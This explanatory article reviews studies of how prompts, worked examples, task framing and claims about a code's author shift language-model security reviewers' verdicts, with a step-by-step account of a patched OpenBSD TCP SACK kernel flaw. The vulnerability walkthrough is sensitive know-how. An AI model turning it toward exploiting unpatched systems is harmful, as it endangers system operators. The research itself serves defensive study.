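# How the review protocol changes whether language models find security flaws that take several steps of reasoning

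## What a language-model code reviewer does and which flaws are hard for it

Security code review means reading source code to find mistakes that would let someone do something they should not be able to do, such as crash a server or open another person's files. Such a mistake is called a vulnerability, or flaw for short. One public list, CVE, gives each catalogued flaw its own number, and another, CWE, sorts flaws into types.

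People have long done this work by hand, with help from static analysers, which check code for defects against fixed rules without running it. *Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Vulnerability Detection* (2026) points out that analysers such as Infer and Coverity are predictable but find only the patterns that somebody has written down as a rule. Language models have roughly the opposite strengths and weaknesses. They can follow what code means and reason from one function to another, but their explanation of why a pointer is probably valid does not prove that it is. From here on, "reviewer" means a language model that does this work, alone or as an agent with tools.

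Developers use such reviewers mainly to review pull requests and to search whole repositories. In a pull-request review, the reviewer examines one proposed change before the team merges it. Anthropic sells a service of this kind, Code Review, in which several agents read the change and the surrounding code in parallel, each looking for a different class of problem. A further step checks their candidate findings against what the code does, and those that pass appear as comments on the relevant lines, with a severity and the reasoning behind each. A repository review searches an entire existing code base. Anthropic's plugin for this, Claude Security, reports each finding with an impact, a severity, a confidence level, a CWE type and a recommendation. OpenAI's *Codex Security* describes a competing product that goes through a repository commit by commit and tries to confirm likely flaws in an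 isolated environment before reporting them.

Experiments mostly use a much simpler setup. In *Words Speak Louder Than Code*, Shahriar, Cai and colleagues (2026) gave models an instruction with any added information, the code, and a format for the answer. The format asked for a verdict of safe or vulnerable, a location, and an explanation. They limited the explanation to ten words to keep models comparable, and acknowledge that this may have constrained the models' reasoning.

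### The parts of a review protocol

The review protocol is everything about a review except the model and the code under test. Protocols can differ greatly. Shahriar and colleagues gave eight models single functions to learn how context affects the verdict. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Anthropic had that model search whole projects for previously unknown flaws.

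| Part of the protocol | Shahriar and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | A security-reviewer role and, in the neutral version, one sentence asking whether the code is safe or vulnerable | One paragraph that amounts to a request to find a vulnerability |
| Added information | None in the neutral version; in others, a line about the author or an earlier verdict | A file to concentrate on, taken from the model's own ranking of files |
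| Code within reach | One function | The whole project |
| Tools | None | A container where the model can run the program and use a debugger |
| Runs | One per condition, three on a subset | About a thousand on the operating system OpenBSD |
| Output rules | Verdict, location and short explanation in a fixed format | Either "no bug" or a report with a demonstration, which a second agent then checks |

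Changing any row can change the result, even with the same model and code. The instructions include the framing, or how the task is worded, such as whether the model is asked to confirm that code is safe or to look for violations. Users can also set the standard of evidence. For example, Anthropic's customers can require any claim about the code's behaviour to cite a file and line, which is meant to reduce false alarms.

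Added information is often a threat model. OpenAI's *Improving the threat model* describes this as a short security summary of a repository that covers where untrusted input enters, which parts trust which, and where sensitive data goes. Codex Security uses it as context for later scans. Anthropic accepts similar notes and warns that "a wrong statement can hide a vulnerability". It also tells users that two scans of the same code can produce different findings, and advises a second scan when the first finds less than they expected. Repetition adds expense, though, as each pull-request review averages $15 to $25 at Anthropic's prices.

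The harness is the software around the model that chooses what it reads, gives it tools and processes its answers. *LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (2026) compared five specialised harnesses with two general coding agents and reported that a specialised harness may do worse than a general agent built on the same model. One of the specialised harnesses, RepoAudit, uses the model mainly to trace paths through the program and leaves the judgement to fixed logic, so a mistake in a path goes straight into the result, even if the model would have reached a different verdict.

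Fort's *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos*, an April 2026 article for the security vendor AISLE, divides a review into four stages: scanning a large code base for places worth reading, spotting what is wrong in a given place, sorting true findings from false ones, and writing the fix. An experiment that gives the reviewer one suspicious function tests only the second stage, so a good score is no evidence that the reviewer would have opened the right file.

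### Pattern flaws and multi-step flaws

A reader can recognise a pattern flaw from a few adjacent lines. Shahriar and colleagues give the examples of a copy into memory without a length check and a function that plainly frees the same memory twice. A multi-step flaw is visible only when the reader combines several facts about the code, often from different places, each of which may look fine.

*To Err Is Machine* (Steenhoek, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) breaks detection into three steps: locate the relevant statements, understand what each does, and connect the facts. In one example, a program reads input into a buffer and later accesses the position equal to the text's length minus one. A reviewer has to locate the allocation and the access, understand that the user can leave the buffer empty, making the length zero, and connect these facts to see that the program can read position minus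 one, outside the buffer. The patched version is almost identical but checks the length first, and a competent reviewer has to notice that check and conclude that the flaw is gone.

Language models may now fail at a different step than they did in early 2024. Steenhoek and colleagues read 300 responses from 14 models of that period and found mistakes about individual statements in 43% of them and faulty logic in 9%. Of 159 explanations that dealt with a bounds check or a null check, half were wrong. Those models did barely better than chance overall and are now outdated. More recently, in *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) had deepseek-chat audit 30 pairs of flawed and fixed functions, and it judged only 10 pairs correctly. Its statements about local code were nearly always right, and its errors were omissions and errors of judgement. This preliminary study covered only one model and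 30 pairs, but its results fit the idea that models now find it harder to combine facts about code than to read them.

Shahriar and colleagues tried to measure the difference. Two of them independently sorted the 14 most common CWE types in their C and C++ test code into pattern-matchable types, such as out-of-bounds writes and double frees, and types that need reasoning about program state, object lifetimes, exceptional paths or arithmetic, such as division by zero and use after free. They agreed on 13 of the 14. With a neutral prompt, four models on average flagged about 91% of the functions with pattern-matchable flaws and 79% of the functions with flaws that need reasoning.

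The sorting is coarse because it groups flaws by type instead of assessing each one. A buffer overflow can be a single careless copy or involve three steps, as in the empty-buffer example. The 12-point difference therefore probably understates the gap between the easiest and hardest cases.

### The OpenBSD flaw as a chain of facts

A 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, is a better example of a hard case. Carlini and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw, which OpenBSD has since patched. It was in the code that handles TCP, the protocol computers use to exchange streams of data reliably.

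A TCP sender numbers the bytes it sends, and the receiver acknowledges those that arrive. Selective acknowledgement (SACK), an extension proposed in 1996, lets the receiver acknowledge separate ranges, so the sender doesn't have to resend everything after a gap. OpenBSD added it in 1998. Its kernel keeps a linked list of "holes", which are ranges it has sent but the receiver has not yet acknowledged. If it has sent bytes 1 to 20 and the receiver has acknowledged 1 to 10 and 15 to 20, the list contains one hole, 11 to 14. When a new acknowledgement arrives, the code goes through the list, shrinks or deletes the holes that the acknowledgement fills, and appends a new hole if there is a further gap.

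Four facts matter:

1. The code checks that the end of the acknowledged range is within the limits of what it has sent. It makes no such check on the start of the range, so the lower bound is missing.
2. It compares two sequence numbers by subtracting one from the other and looking at the sign of the result. For numbers very far apart, the subtraction wraps around and the sign comes out wrong.
3. The walk can delete the only hole and leave the list empty.
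4. The append step writes through a pointer to the last hole. With an empty list that pointer is null, and the write crashes the kernel.

None of these is alarming alone. Carlini and colleagues say the missing check is usually harmless, since acknowledging bytes −5 to 10 has the same effect as acknowledging 1 to 10. The empty list seems harmless too. Deleting the hole requires the range to start at or below the start of the hole, and appending a new one requires it to start above everything acknowledged so far, so a reader who assumes ordinary arithmetic will conclude that both cannot happen at once and move on.

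That conclusion fails because the code compares two numbers by subtracting them and checking the sign of the result. A smaller example uses 8-bit signed numbers, which run from −128 to 127. To compare 140 with 10, the machine computes 140 − 10 = 130, which does not fit, so it reads the result as 130 − 256 = −126. That is negative, so 140 counts as below 10. But 140 − 20 = 120 fits and is positive, so 140 also counts as above 20. TCP does the same arithmetic with 32-bit numbers. The method is correct as long as the two numbers lie within half the range of each other. Genuine sequence numbers always do, but without the lower-bound check, the code does not guarantee that the numbers it compares are that close.

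The patch that OpenBSD (2026) issued on 25 March adds two conditions, one at each end of the chain, and leaves the comparison unchanged. The code now skips a range whose start lies below the oldest unacknowledged byte, and it appends a hole only if the pointer is not null. The two changes are about a hundred lines apart in the same function. Between them, the code compares sequence numbers using SEQ_LT and SEQ_GT, so the subtraction is not visible where the comparison is made. Just below the line that needed the null check, a programmer had written in a comment that the last hole is p "(and it's not NULL)".

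Fort contrasts this with a flaw in FreeBSD, a related operating system. He calls it a straightforward buffer overflow, in which the code copies data into a fixed-size buffer using a length that comes from the network. All eight small models he tried in April 2026 found the FreeBSD flaw when he gave them the function, but only GPT-OSS-120b recovered the full OpenBSD chain.

### Recall, false alarms and precision

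To score a reviewer, researchers need an answer key, the record of which flaws are really in the test code. They then count the flawed samples that the reviewer flags (true positives, TP) and misses (false negatives, FN), and the sound samples that it flags (false positives, FP) and clears (true negatives, TN). Three ratios follow:

- Recall, or the detection rate, is the share of truly flawed samples that the reviewer flags: TP / (TP + FN).
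- The false-positive rate is the share of sound samples that it wrongly flags: FP / (FP + TN).
- Precision is the share of flagged samples that are truly flawed: TP / (TP + FP).

A reviewer can reach a recall of 100% by calling everything vulnerable, so high recall alone does not show that it understands a flaw. The best test of whether it does uses a vulnerable and patched pair, which is the same function before and after its security fix. The reviewer should flag the first version and clear the second. The two versions are so alike that it cannot do this by noticing that the code looks old, careless or dangerous in general.

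To measure a protocol's effect, researchers run two protocols on the same code and subtract one's scores from the other's. Shahriar and colleagues call the change in recall the recall gap and the change in the false-positive rate the false-positive gap. Neither gap is very useful without the other, as an invented example shows. Suppose a researcher has 100 flawed functions and their 100 patched versions, and tests one model on them with two prompts.

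| | Prompt A | Prompt B | Gap (B minus A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions flagged | 40 of 100 | 75 of 100 | |
| Patched functions flagged | 38 of 100 | 73 of 100 | |
| Recall | 40% | 75% | +35 points |
| False-positive rate | 38% | 73% | +35 points |
| Precision | 40/78 = 51.3% | 75/148 = 50.7% | −0.6 points |

Prompt B makes the reviewer more likely to flag a function, but no better at telling flawed versions from patched ones. It nearly doubles the number of flaws found, but recall alone is misleading here because false alarms rise by exactly as much. A flag is still right only about half the time, as it would be if functions were flagged at random on a balanced set. Using prompt A and then randomly flagging 58% of the functions the reviewer had passed would give almost the same result, with totals of 75 flawed and about 74 patched functions flagged.

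Scoring the reviewer by pair leads to the same conclusion. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (Ding, Fu and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four outcomes for a pair: the reviewer gets both versions right, calls both vulnerable, calls both safe, or gets them backwards. A pair in which it flags both versions adds one to the count of flagged vulnerable functions and one to the count of flagged safe functions, so it doesn't affect the difference between them. That difference equals the number of pairs the reviewer got right minus the number it got backwards, and it is 40 − 38 = 2 under prompt A and 75 − 73 = 2 under prompt B.

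Some popular summary scores hide all this. In the example, the F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.45 to 0.60, so a paper that reported only F1 would show an improvement.

Real results can look much like the invented ones. Across the 48 combinations of model and wording that Shahriar and colleagues tried on C and C++ code, recall and the false-positive rate rose and fell nearly one for one, while precision stayed close to one half. Since there were equal numbers of flawed and patched functions, precision near one half means that the reviewers flagged most of the patched versions too. Part of the advantage on pattern flaws, 91% against 79%, may therefore arise because the reviewers flag code of that kind more often, whether or not it is flawed.

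### PrimeVul, a source of pairs

Many of these experiments use PrimeVul, a dataset Ding and colleagues published in March 2024. It contains 6,968 vulnerable and 228,800 benign C and C++ functions from 755 open-source projects. The researchers merged four earlier collections and removed duplicates, including copies that differed only in spacing. In one of the earlier collections, 18.9% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data.

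Labelling was the harder problem. Earlier collections usually marked every function changed by a flaw-fixing commit as vulnerable, although such commits often tidy up other code too. PrimeVul labels a function vulnerable only if it is the only one the commit changed, or if the flaw's entry in the US National Vulnerability Database names either the function or a file in which the commit changed no other function. In hand checks, these labels were much more accurate than the older automatic ones, but still contained some errors. The rules also favour flaws that can be fixed by changing one function, so PrimeVul probably has fewer flaws that span several functions.

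Ding and colleagues split the data by date, with the oldest 80% for training, the next 10% for tuning and the newest 10% for testing, so that no model is tested on a flaw after training on its later fix. They kept only pairs whose two versions share at least 80% of their text. The paper reports 5,480 pairs, but *Residual Risk Assessment in Benign Code* (2026) found 3,789 in the public release, and Shahriar and colleagues worked with 435 test pairs, while the original paper lists 564. The original paper also reports 140 CWE types, but the version that *Retrieve, Reproduce, Reveal* (2026) used has 94. Two studies that report PrimeVul scores may therefore have tested different functions.

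Ding and colleagues distrust plain accuracy because the full collection has about 33 benign functions for every vulnerable one, so a reviewer that never flagged anything would be right on 97% of the test set. When they trained UniXcoder, a small code model, on an older collection and tested it on PrimeVul, it had an accuracy of 97.27% but called both versions safe in 98.76% of the pairs. The imbalance also lowers precision. If the reviewer in the invented example raised false alarms on ordinary code as often as on patched code, only about 3% of its flags would be right under either prompt.

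PrimeVul becomes a weaker test over time because its flaws and their fixes have been public for years, and the training data of a 2026 model may include them. Carlini and colleagues give this as a reason to test on unknown flaws instead, since a model may have memorized the known ones. Memorization is a bigger concern for absolute scores than for the gap between two protocols, because the same model is tested under both, though one prompt might still trigger more recall than the other.

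## Experiments that change the prompting technique

The instructions are the cheapest part of a review protocol to change, and most experiments choose among a few standard prompting techniques that people developed for other tasks. Camarato, Hmaiti and colleagues (2026), in *PromptAudit*, compared five of them in May 2026:

- A direct question, or zero-shot prompt, asks the model to judge the code and to keep any explanation brief.
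- Worked examples, or few-shot prompting, put labelled samples in front of the code under review. One pair in PromptAudit shows a function that copies a message into a fixed-size buffer, first without a length check and then with one.
- Step-by-step reasoning, or chain of thought, asks the model to work through inputs, validation, memory safety and logic.
- Adaptive step-by-step reasoning asks for a brief explanation of obvious cases and full reasoning only where the code does something risky, such as pointer arithmetic.
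- A vote, or self-consistency, runs the same prompt several times and takes the majority verdict. PromptAudit ran the adaptive prompt five times.

Step-by-step reasoning should help models find multi-step flaws because a model can draw on the text it has already written. For example, if it has written that a length can be zero, it can use that fact later in its answer.

### How PromptAudit worked

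Camarato and colleagues randomly drew 1,000 CVEs from CVEfixes, a public collection that links catalogued flaws to the commits that fixed them. This gave 6,074 code samples in 16 programming languages, half from before a fix and half from after. They ran five open-weight models (DeepSeek-Coder, Mistral, Gemma, Falcon and CodeLlama), all of which have about 7 billion parameters or fewer and are small and old by 2026 standards.

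Only the prompt template changed. The decoding settings stayed fixed, with low randomness in how the model picked each next word and a maximum of 250 tokens (word pieces) per answer. The same program checked every answer for a verdict on the first line, then for a phrase such as "the code is safe", and finally for keywords anywhere in the text. If it found nothing or conflicting signals, it recorded an abstention.

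The abstention rate is the share of samples that end without a verdict, and coverage is the share that end with one. Recall counts an abstention on flawed code as a miss. The main score, effective F1, is F1 multiplied by coverage, so abstaining on flawed code lowers it through both recall and coverage. Falcon with voting, for example, had a precision of 0.517 and a recall of 0.216, which gives an F1 of 0.304. It reached a verdict on only 24% of samples, so its effective F1 was 0.073.

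The first table gives recall in per cent, with the abstention rate in brackets.

| Model | Direct question | Worked examples | Step by step | Adaptive | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 22.4 (1.3) | 49.7 (14.3) | 22.7 (1.1) | 22.6 (0.5) | 29.7 (61.0) |
| Mistral | 43.8 (0.7) | 35.9 (1.5) | 42.3 (0.1) | 28.0 (0.3) | 37.5 (51.1) |
| Gemma | 6.0 (0.0) | 6.3 (0.0) | 42.0 (0.0) | 5.7 (0.0) | 48.6 (39.2) |
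| Falcon | 48.0 (31.7) | 54.0 (28.0) | 54.1 (27.5) | 22.3 (48.2) | 21.6 (76.0) |
| CodeLlama | 86.5 (5.5) | 70.4 (11.9) | 68.5 (7.7) | 27.9 (4.5) | 47.6 (49.0) |
| Mean coverage | 92 | 89 | 93 | 89 | 45 |

The second gives effective F1.

| Model | Direct question | Worked examples | Step by step | Adaptive | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder | 0.305 | 0.435 | 0.307 | 0.307 | 0.149 |
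| Mistral | 0.463 | 0.417 | 0.465 | 0.362 | 0.212 |
| Gemma | 0.109 | 0.115 | 0.451 | 0.102 | 0.304 |
| Falcon | 0.336 | 0.377 | 0.380 | 0.159 | 0.073 |
| CodeLlama | 0.593 | 0.510 | 0.530 | 0.340 | 0.247 |
| Mean | 0.361 | 0.371 | 0.427 | 0.254 | 0.197 |

Step-by-step reasoning has the highest mean, but its lead over the direct question comes entirely from Gemma. Without Gemma, both techniques average 0.42.

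Effective F1 also has the same weakness as plain F1. On a balanced set, calling every sample vulnerable would score 0.67, which is higher than any score in the table. CodeLlama with a direct question comes closest to that score, and by Camarato and colleagues' counts, it wrongly flagged 89% of the fixed samples.

Precision hardly changed, staying between 0.487 and 0.531 in 23 of the 25 combinations. The two exceptions were both Gemma at a recall of about 6%. Recall ranged from 6% to 86%, but the false-positive rate calculated from the same counts was within four points of recall in all 25 combinations. A difference in recall between two of these prompts therefore came with an almost equal difference in false-positive rate, as Shahriar and colleagues also found when they varied the wording. Camarato and colleagues compare the prompt to a hidden decision threshold, and I think their data support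 that reading well, because these templates changed how often a model answered "vulnerable" but barely changed its ability to tell flawed code from fixed code.

### Why adaptive reasoning and voting scored badly

Recall was lower with the adaptive prompt than with the step-by-step prompt for all five models, though the difference was negligible for DeepSeek-Coder. Camarato and colleagues suggest that the adaptive prompt also requires the models to decide whether the code needs analysis, and that the models default to "safe".

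This is doubtful because every template in the main experiment told the model to put its verdict on the first line and any explanation after it. The model could not base its verdict on reasoning it had not yet written, so even the step-by-step prompt tested the effect of a longer instruction more than the effect of reasoning. The wording more likely caused the drop. The step-by-step template lists types of flaw and tells the model to look for them carefully, while the adaptive template lists none and mentions code that is obviously safe.

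Camarato and colleagues tried putting the verdict last on a subset of 1,232 samples. Mean abstention rose from 9.2% to 32.6%, and mean effective F1 fell from 0.347 to 0.248. For Mistral with step-by-step reasoning, abstention rose from 0.2% to 50%. The 250-token limit probably explains much of this, since a model that reasons at length can run out of tokens before it reaches a verdict. The experiment was therefore not a fair test of reasoning before the verdict.

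The subset results also cast doubt on the drop itself. When the verdict came first, as in the main experiment, CodeLlama's F1 with the adaptive prompt was 0.633 on the subset but 0.356 on the full data. On the subset, it scored slightly higher with the adaptive prompt than with the step-by-step one.

A bigger problem with voting is that disagreement alone cannot explain the abstentions, although Camarato and colleagues attribute them to it. Their rule gives no verdict unless one label wins a majority of the five answers. Because there are only two labels, five readable answers always produce a majority, so a sample can end without one only if at least one answer is unreadable. Gemma produced no unreadable answers when it ran the adaptive prompt once per sample, but with voting it abstained on 39% of samples.

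Gemma's reported recall of 49% with voting is also inconsistent with its single-answer results. A majority takes three votes out of five, so if single answers flag about 6% of the flawed samples, the vote can flag at most about 10% of them. On the subset, Gemma's vote abstained on 0.1% of samples and scored almost the same as a single answer, as expected. The paper does not explain the discrepancy. The full voting run probably differed from its description, so it is weak evidence against voting.

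### What a comparison of templates can measure

PromptAudit held everything but the template fixed, so a reader can attribute a large difference between two columns to the template. But it used only one template for each technique, and another way of asking for step-by-step reasoning might score differently, so the results don't justify a conclusion about the technique itself. It also ran each combination only once, with a fixed seed, so the tables don't show how much the scores vary from run to run.

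PromptAudit's labels are also rough, because it counts every code file that a fix commit changed as vulnerable before the commit and safe after it. PrimeVul's stricter rules were meant to correct this practice. The samples omit the code that calls them, so some lack enough information for a verdict, and abstaining on those is reasonable. The label noise pulls precision towards one half whatever the prompt, and may hide some real differences in skill.

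Like other tests on isolated snippets, PromptAudit does not cover agents that can open files. An agent that lacks a fact about a caller can read the caller's code, whereas a model given only a snippet has to guess or abstain. The prompt may also affect which files an agent opens and when it stops looking.

### Earlier comparisons, 2023 to 2025

An older experiment found a much larger benefit from prompting. In *LLMs Cannot Reliably Identify and Reason About Security Vulnerabilities (Yet?)*, Ullah, Han and colleagues (2023) built a test framework called SecLLMHolmes and tried 17 prompts on eight models. The main test used 48 short C and Python programs they wrote themselves, half flawed and half patched.

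GPT-4 judged 27 of the 48 programs correctly when asked a plain question. Adding "Lets think step by step" raised this to 34, and a procedure modelled on how human experts work raised it to 41. The best prompts combined worked examples with step-by-step reasoning and reached 43. GPT-4 got better at telling programs with flaws from those without, and did not just flag more code, because flagging every program would get only 24 right.

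However, the task was easier than a real review because each prompt named the type of flaw to look for and the worked examples showed the same type. The other prompts also helped CodeLlama 34B little. It got 29 right with the plain question and at most 31 with any other prompt.

Sixteen of the programs were hard cases, in which functions that were safe alone could be vulnerable together. GPT-4's best score on these was 12 without worked examples and 14 with them, compared with 14 and 16 on the easy programs. One patched program built a database query in one function, and another function safely passed the query and its parameters separately to the database library. None of the models traced the query from one function to the other.

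A small change in wording could matter as much as a change of technique. One flawed program allowed four bytes of output for each input character, but replaced every ampersand with five characters. With randomness set to zero, GPT-4 found the flaw in none of ten runs with the plain question, in eight when the prompt called it a helpful assistant, and in two when the prompt called it a security expert. This was a single program, but finding its flaw required the model to connect two facts.

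The benefit mostly disappeared on real code. *A Comprehensive Study of the Capabilities of Large Language Models* (Steenhoek, Alam and colleagues, 2024), the first version of *To Err Is Machine*, tested eleven models, including GPT-4, on 50 pairs of vulnerable and patched code from open-source projects. A direct question worked best for four models, randomly chosen examples for four, examples similar to the code under review for two, and examples with reasoning steps taken from a static analyser's output for one. Six of the eleven models did worse than random guessing when given examples with explanations adapted from CVE entries.

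Steenhoek and colleagues scored the models by balanced accuracy, which is the average of recall and the share of sound samples correctly cleared. Guessing scores 0.5 on this measure, and the models scored between 0.5 and 0.63. On average, they failed to tell the vulnerable version of the code from the fixed one in 76% of pairs.

Arastoo Zibaeirad and Marco Vieira built VulnSage, a test set with larger samples. It covers 593 flaws from projects such as the Linux kernel and Mozilla, and most samples contain several functions. *Reasoning with LLMs for Zero-Shot Vulnerability Detection* (Zibaeirad, 2025) reports results for ten models with four prompts: a direct question, step-by-step reasoning, a structured "Think" prompt, and "Think & Verify", which asks the model to check its findings and rate its confidence.

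| Prompt | Flawed samples judged correctly | Patched samples judged correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 36.7% | 34.0% |
| Step by step | 44.9% | 54.9% |
| Think | 55.5% | 51.6% |
| Think & Verify | 57.9% | 57.7% |

Zibaeirad concludes that structured reasoning substantially improves performance, but the direct question is a questionable baseline. When asked directly, Qwen2.5-Coder 7B recognised 0.3% of the flawed samples and only 50% of the patched ones. A model that calls nearly all flawed code safe should also call nearly all patched code safe, so some of its answers may have been in a form that the scoring could not use.

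Comparing step-by-step reasoning with Think & Verify avoids that problem. Unsure answers, which count as wrong, fell from about 20% to 9% with Think & Verify. Among the remaining answers, the average share correct rose from roughly 56% to 63% on flawed code and fell from 69% to 64% on patched code. The verification step seems to have led models to give more verdicts and to call code flawed more often, with little improvement in telling flawed code from patched code.

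Some of the constraints on these studies no longer apply. Steenhoek and colleagues left out long functions because some of their models could read only about 2,000 tokens, and Ullah and colleagues cut real source files down to 6,144 tokens. Leading models now reason before answering without being told to, so an instruction to think step by step probably adds less than it did for GPT-4 in 2023, though it can still change the verdicts. In VulnSage, the step-by-step prompt cut the share of flawed samples that two small DeepSeek-R1 reasoning models caught from 66% to 33%, and raised their score on patched samples from 29% to 66%.

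### Which worked examples the prompt contains

Studies disagree about whether worked examples help. *Explaining Software Vulnerabilities with Large Language Models* (2025) compared 22 models and found that prompts without examples worked better. Part of the disagreement may come from the choice of examples. Hannan (2026) varied this choice directly in *The Impact of Few-Shot Examples for LLM-Based Code Vulnerability Detection*.

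Hannan tested two methods of picking training samples, and combinations of them, on Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, Gemma 3 4B and an August 2025 version of GPT-5-mini. One method picked the samples most similar to the code under review. The other picked samples that the model had previously judged wrongly, on the theory that these would correct its weaknesses.

On 76 Python functions, half of them flawed, GPT-5-mini's accuracy rose from 76% with no examples to 89% with examples similar to the code under review. Its recall stayed at 84%, so the gain came entirely from false alarms, which fell from 12 of the 38 sound functions to 2. This is one run on a small set, and the similar examples may share a project or coding style with the code under review, which would make the task easier than reviewing unfamiliar code.

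Adding examples to the prompt helped much less with C and C++ code. On 200 PrimeVul functions, GPT-5-mini's accuracy was 53.5% with no examples, 55.5% with similar ones and 57.5% with the best combination. Examples of past mistakes lowered its recall from 75% to 49% and its false-positive rate from 68% to 39%, so accuracy barely changed. The same method had the opposite effect on Qwen, which went from flagging almost nothing to flagging every function. This raised its F1 from near zero to 0.67, but its accuracy stayed at 50%.

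Hannan also estimated which parts of the prompt most influenced Qwen's verdicts when the prompt included similar examples, by tracing the output back to individual input tokens. Of the 50 most influential tokens, 40% to 52% belonged to the examples. Fewer than 2% belonged to the vulnerable code, even when the verdict was correct. These attributions are approximate, but they suggest that a worked example can change a verdict without directing the model to the flaw.

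## Experiments that change what the reviewer is told about the task and the author

Hannan's worked examples contained code. In ordinary use, a reviewer also receives text that doesn't describe how the code works, such as who wrote the code, why the review matters, or the result of an earlier check. In June 2026, Shahriar and colleagues published the main public experiment on how such text affects security verdicts. They kept the code identical, changed a sentence or two in front of it, and compared the answers.

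The study tested five open-weight models (LLaMA 4 Maverick, LLaMA 3.3 70B, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Coder Next and Mistral Small 3) and three commercial ones (GPT 5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro). All eight are older than the strongest models of December 2026. The C and C++ code consisted of 435 pairs of vulnerable and patched functions from PrimeVul, a public collection. The 1,242 Java and 970 Python functions came from CleanVul, which is also public. All of the Java and Python functions were flawed, so the results for those languages can show changes in recall but not in false alarms.

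### The texts and the size of their effects

Each kind of text came in two versions, and each version had a reassuring and an alarming form.

| What varied | Reassuring form | Alarming form |
|---|---|---|
| Author, security background | A principal security engineer who used to work at Project Zero, Google's flaw-hunting team | A newly hired junior developer, just out of university |
| Author, performance record | A long-time contributor with thousands of accepted patches that made the code faster | A first-time contributor whose earlier open-source patch was rejected as inefficient |
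| Task, consequences | Recognising safe code keeps development moving and avoids delays from false alarms | Missing vulnerable code can lead to a damaging breach |
| Task, aim | Verify that the code follows secure coding guidelines | Identify potential violations of those guidelines |
| Earlier check, explicit | An automated security analysis marked the code safe | The same analysis marked it vulnerable |
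| Earlier check, implied | The code passed the pre-merge security checks | The code did not pass them |

The recall gap is recall with the alarming form minus recall with the reassuring form, so a positive gap means the model flagged more of the flawed functions with the alarming form. The next table gives the recall gap on C and C++ code in percentage points, with the false-positive gap in brackets.

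| Model | Author, security | Author, performance | Task, consequences | Task, aim | Check, explicit | Check, implied |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 4 | +13 (+13) | +21 (+19) | +36 (+31) | +15 (+11) | +9 (+9) | +10 (+9) |
| LLaMA 3.3 | +18 (+18) | +46 (+45) | +35 (+37) | +30 (+26) | +41 (+45) | +20 (+19) |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | +17 (+16) | +17 (+20) | +20 (+23) | +22 (+20) | +25 (+20) | +17 (+22) |
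| Qwen3 Coder | +22 (+23) | +11 (+7) | +26 (+30) | +30 (+30) | +28 (+24) | +10 (+9) |
| Mistral Small 3 | +24 (+25) | +26 (+24) | +30 (+27) | +26 (+15) | −9 (−14) | +22 (+22) |
| GPT 5.2 | −4 (−6) | +1 (−3) | +21 (+22) | +11 (+14) | −9 (−11) | 0 (−1) |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1 (−2) | 0 (0) | +14 (+19) | +17 (+23) | +28 (+32) | +10 (+13) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +4 (+3) | 0 (0) | +20 (+21) | +6 (+8) | +4 (+5) | +8 (+16) |

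Shahriar and colleagues summarise the effects as 33.2% for task wording, 23.5% for an earlier result and 18.4% for the author. These are average relative changes in recall, not percentage points. For each model, language and version, they divided the size of the recall gap, ignoring its sign, by the model's recall with a neutral prompt, then averaged the results. For example, LLaMA 3.3 had a neutral recall of 52% on C and C++ code, so its 46-point gap for the author's performance record counts as 88%.

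This method gives extra weight to models that already flag little. DeepSeek's gap of 17 points for the author's security background counts as 52% because its neutral recall was only 33%, while Mistral's larger gap of 24 points counts as 29%. In percentage points on C and C++ code, the average effects are 22 for task wording, 16 for an earlier result and 14 for the author. The order is the same, but the effects of an earlier result and of the author are closer together.

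Of the 144 recall gaps across all models, texts and languages, 133 were statistically significant. Nine of the eleven exceptions involved author text.

### Task wording

Task wording had the most consistent effect. Alarming wording produced higher recall for every model, in every language and with both versions of the text, though the gap in recall arose differently in the two versions.

With the consequences version, nearly all of the gap came from the sentence about the benefit of passing safe code. On C and C++ code, it left recall an average of 25 points below neutral. Every model lost at least 12 points, and LLaMA 3.3 fell from 52% to 11%. The sentence about the harm from a missed flaw changed average recall by only 0.2 points, although individual models moved by between −7 and +8. A team may therefore gain little by adding a warning about breaches to its prompt.

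Shahriar and colleagues suggest that models already associate security review with preventing breaches, whereas keeping development moving is a new reason to pass code. That is plausible, but they did not test it. A simpler explanation is that the reassuring sentence says false alarms cause delays, and the models may have taken this as a preference for flagging less. False alarms did fall, also by about 25 points on average, which is consistent with this explanation.

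Most of the aim version's effect came from its alarming wording. Asking for violations of secure coding guidelines raised recall by an average of 16 points above neutral, while asking the model to verify compliance lowered it by less than 4. Shahriar and colleagues acknowledge that these two tasks are not logically equivalent. Code can break a guideline without containing an exploitable flaw, so a model that flags more code when asked for violations may be following its instructions. With the violations wording, LLaMA 4 flagged 97% of the flawed functions and 99% of the patched ones, which makes its flags useless to a developer. The compliance wording raised recall by 10 points for DeepSeek and 6 for Qwen, though it lowered the average, perhaps because guidelines are a stricter standard than safety.

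*MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested five reviewers on flaws confirmed by working exploits. Telling the reviewers to act as security testers lowered the share of flaws they missed by 10 percentage points for GPT 5.4 and by up to 48 for the small Gemma 4 E4B, but the study measured false alarms for only one of the five.

### The author

The models differed more in how text about the author affected them. Among the five open-weight models, the recall gap averaged 18 points for the security background and 24 for the performance record. None of the three commercial models had a gap above 5 points in either direction on C and C++ code.

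For four of the open-weight models, the security-background gap came mainly from the senior engineer. Attributing the code to that person lowered recall by 7 to 18 points from neutral, while attributing it to the junior developer raised recall by only 3 to 6 points. For the performance record, the larger change usually came from attributing the code to the newcomer with the rejected patch. This raised Mistral's recall by 15 points, while attributing the code to the long-time contributor lowered it by 10.

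Oddly, a record of slow code affected the security verdicts of four of the five open-weight models more than a security career did, though only barely for DeepSeek. The newcomer's description mentions memory bottlenecks, so the models may have treated it as a sign of careless programming in general.

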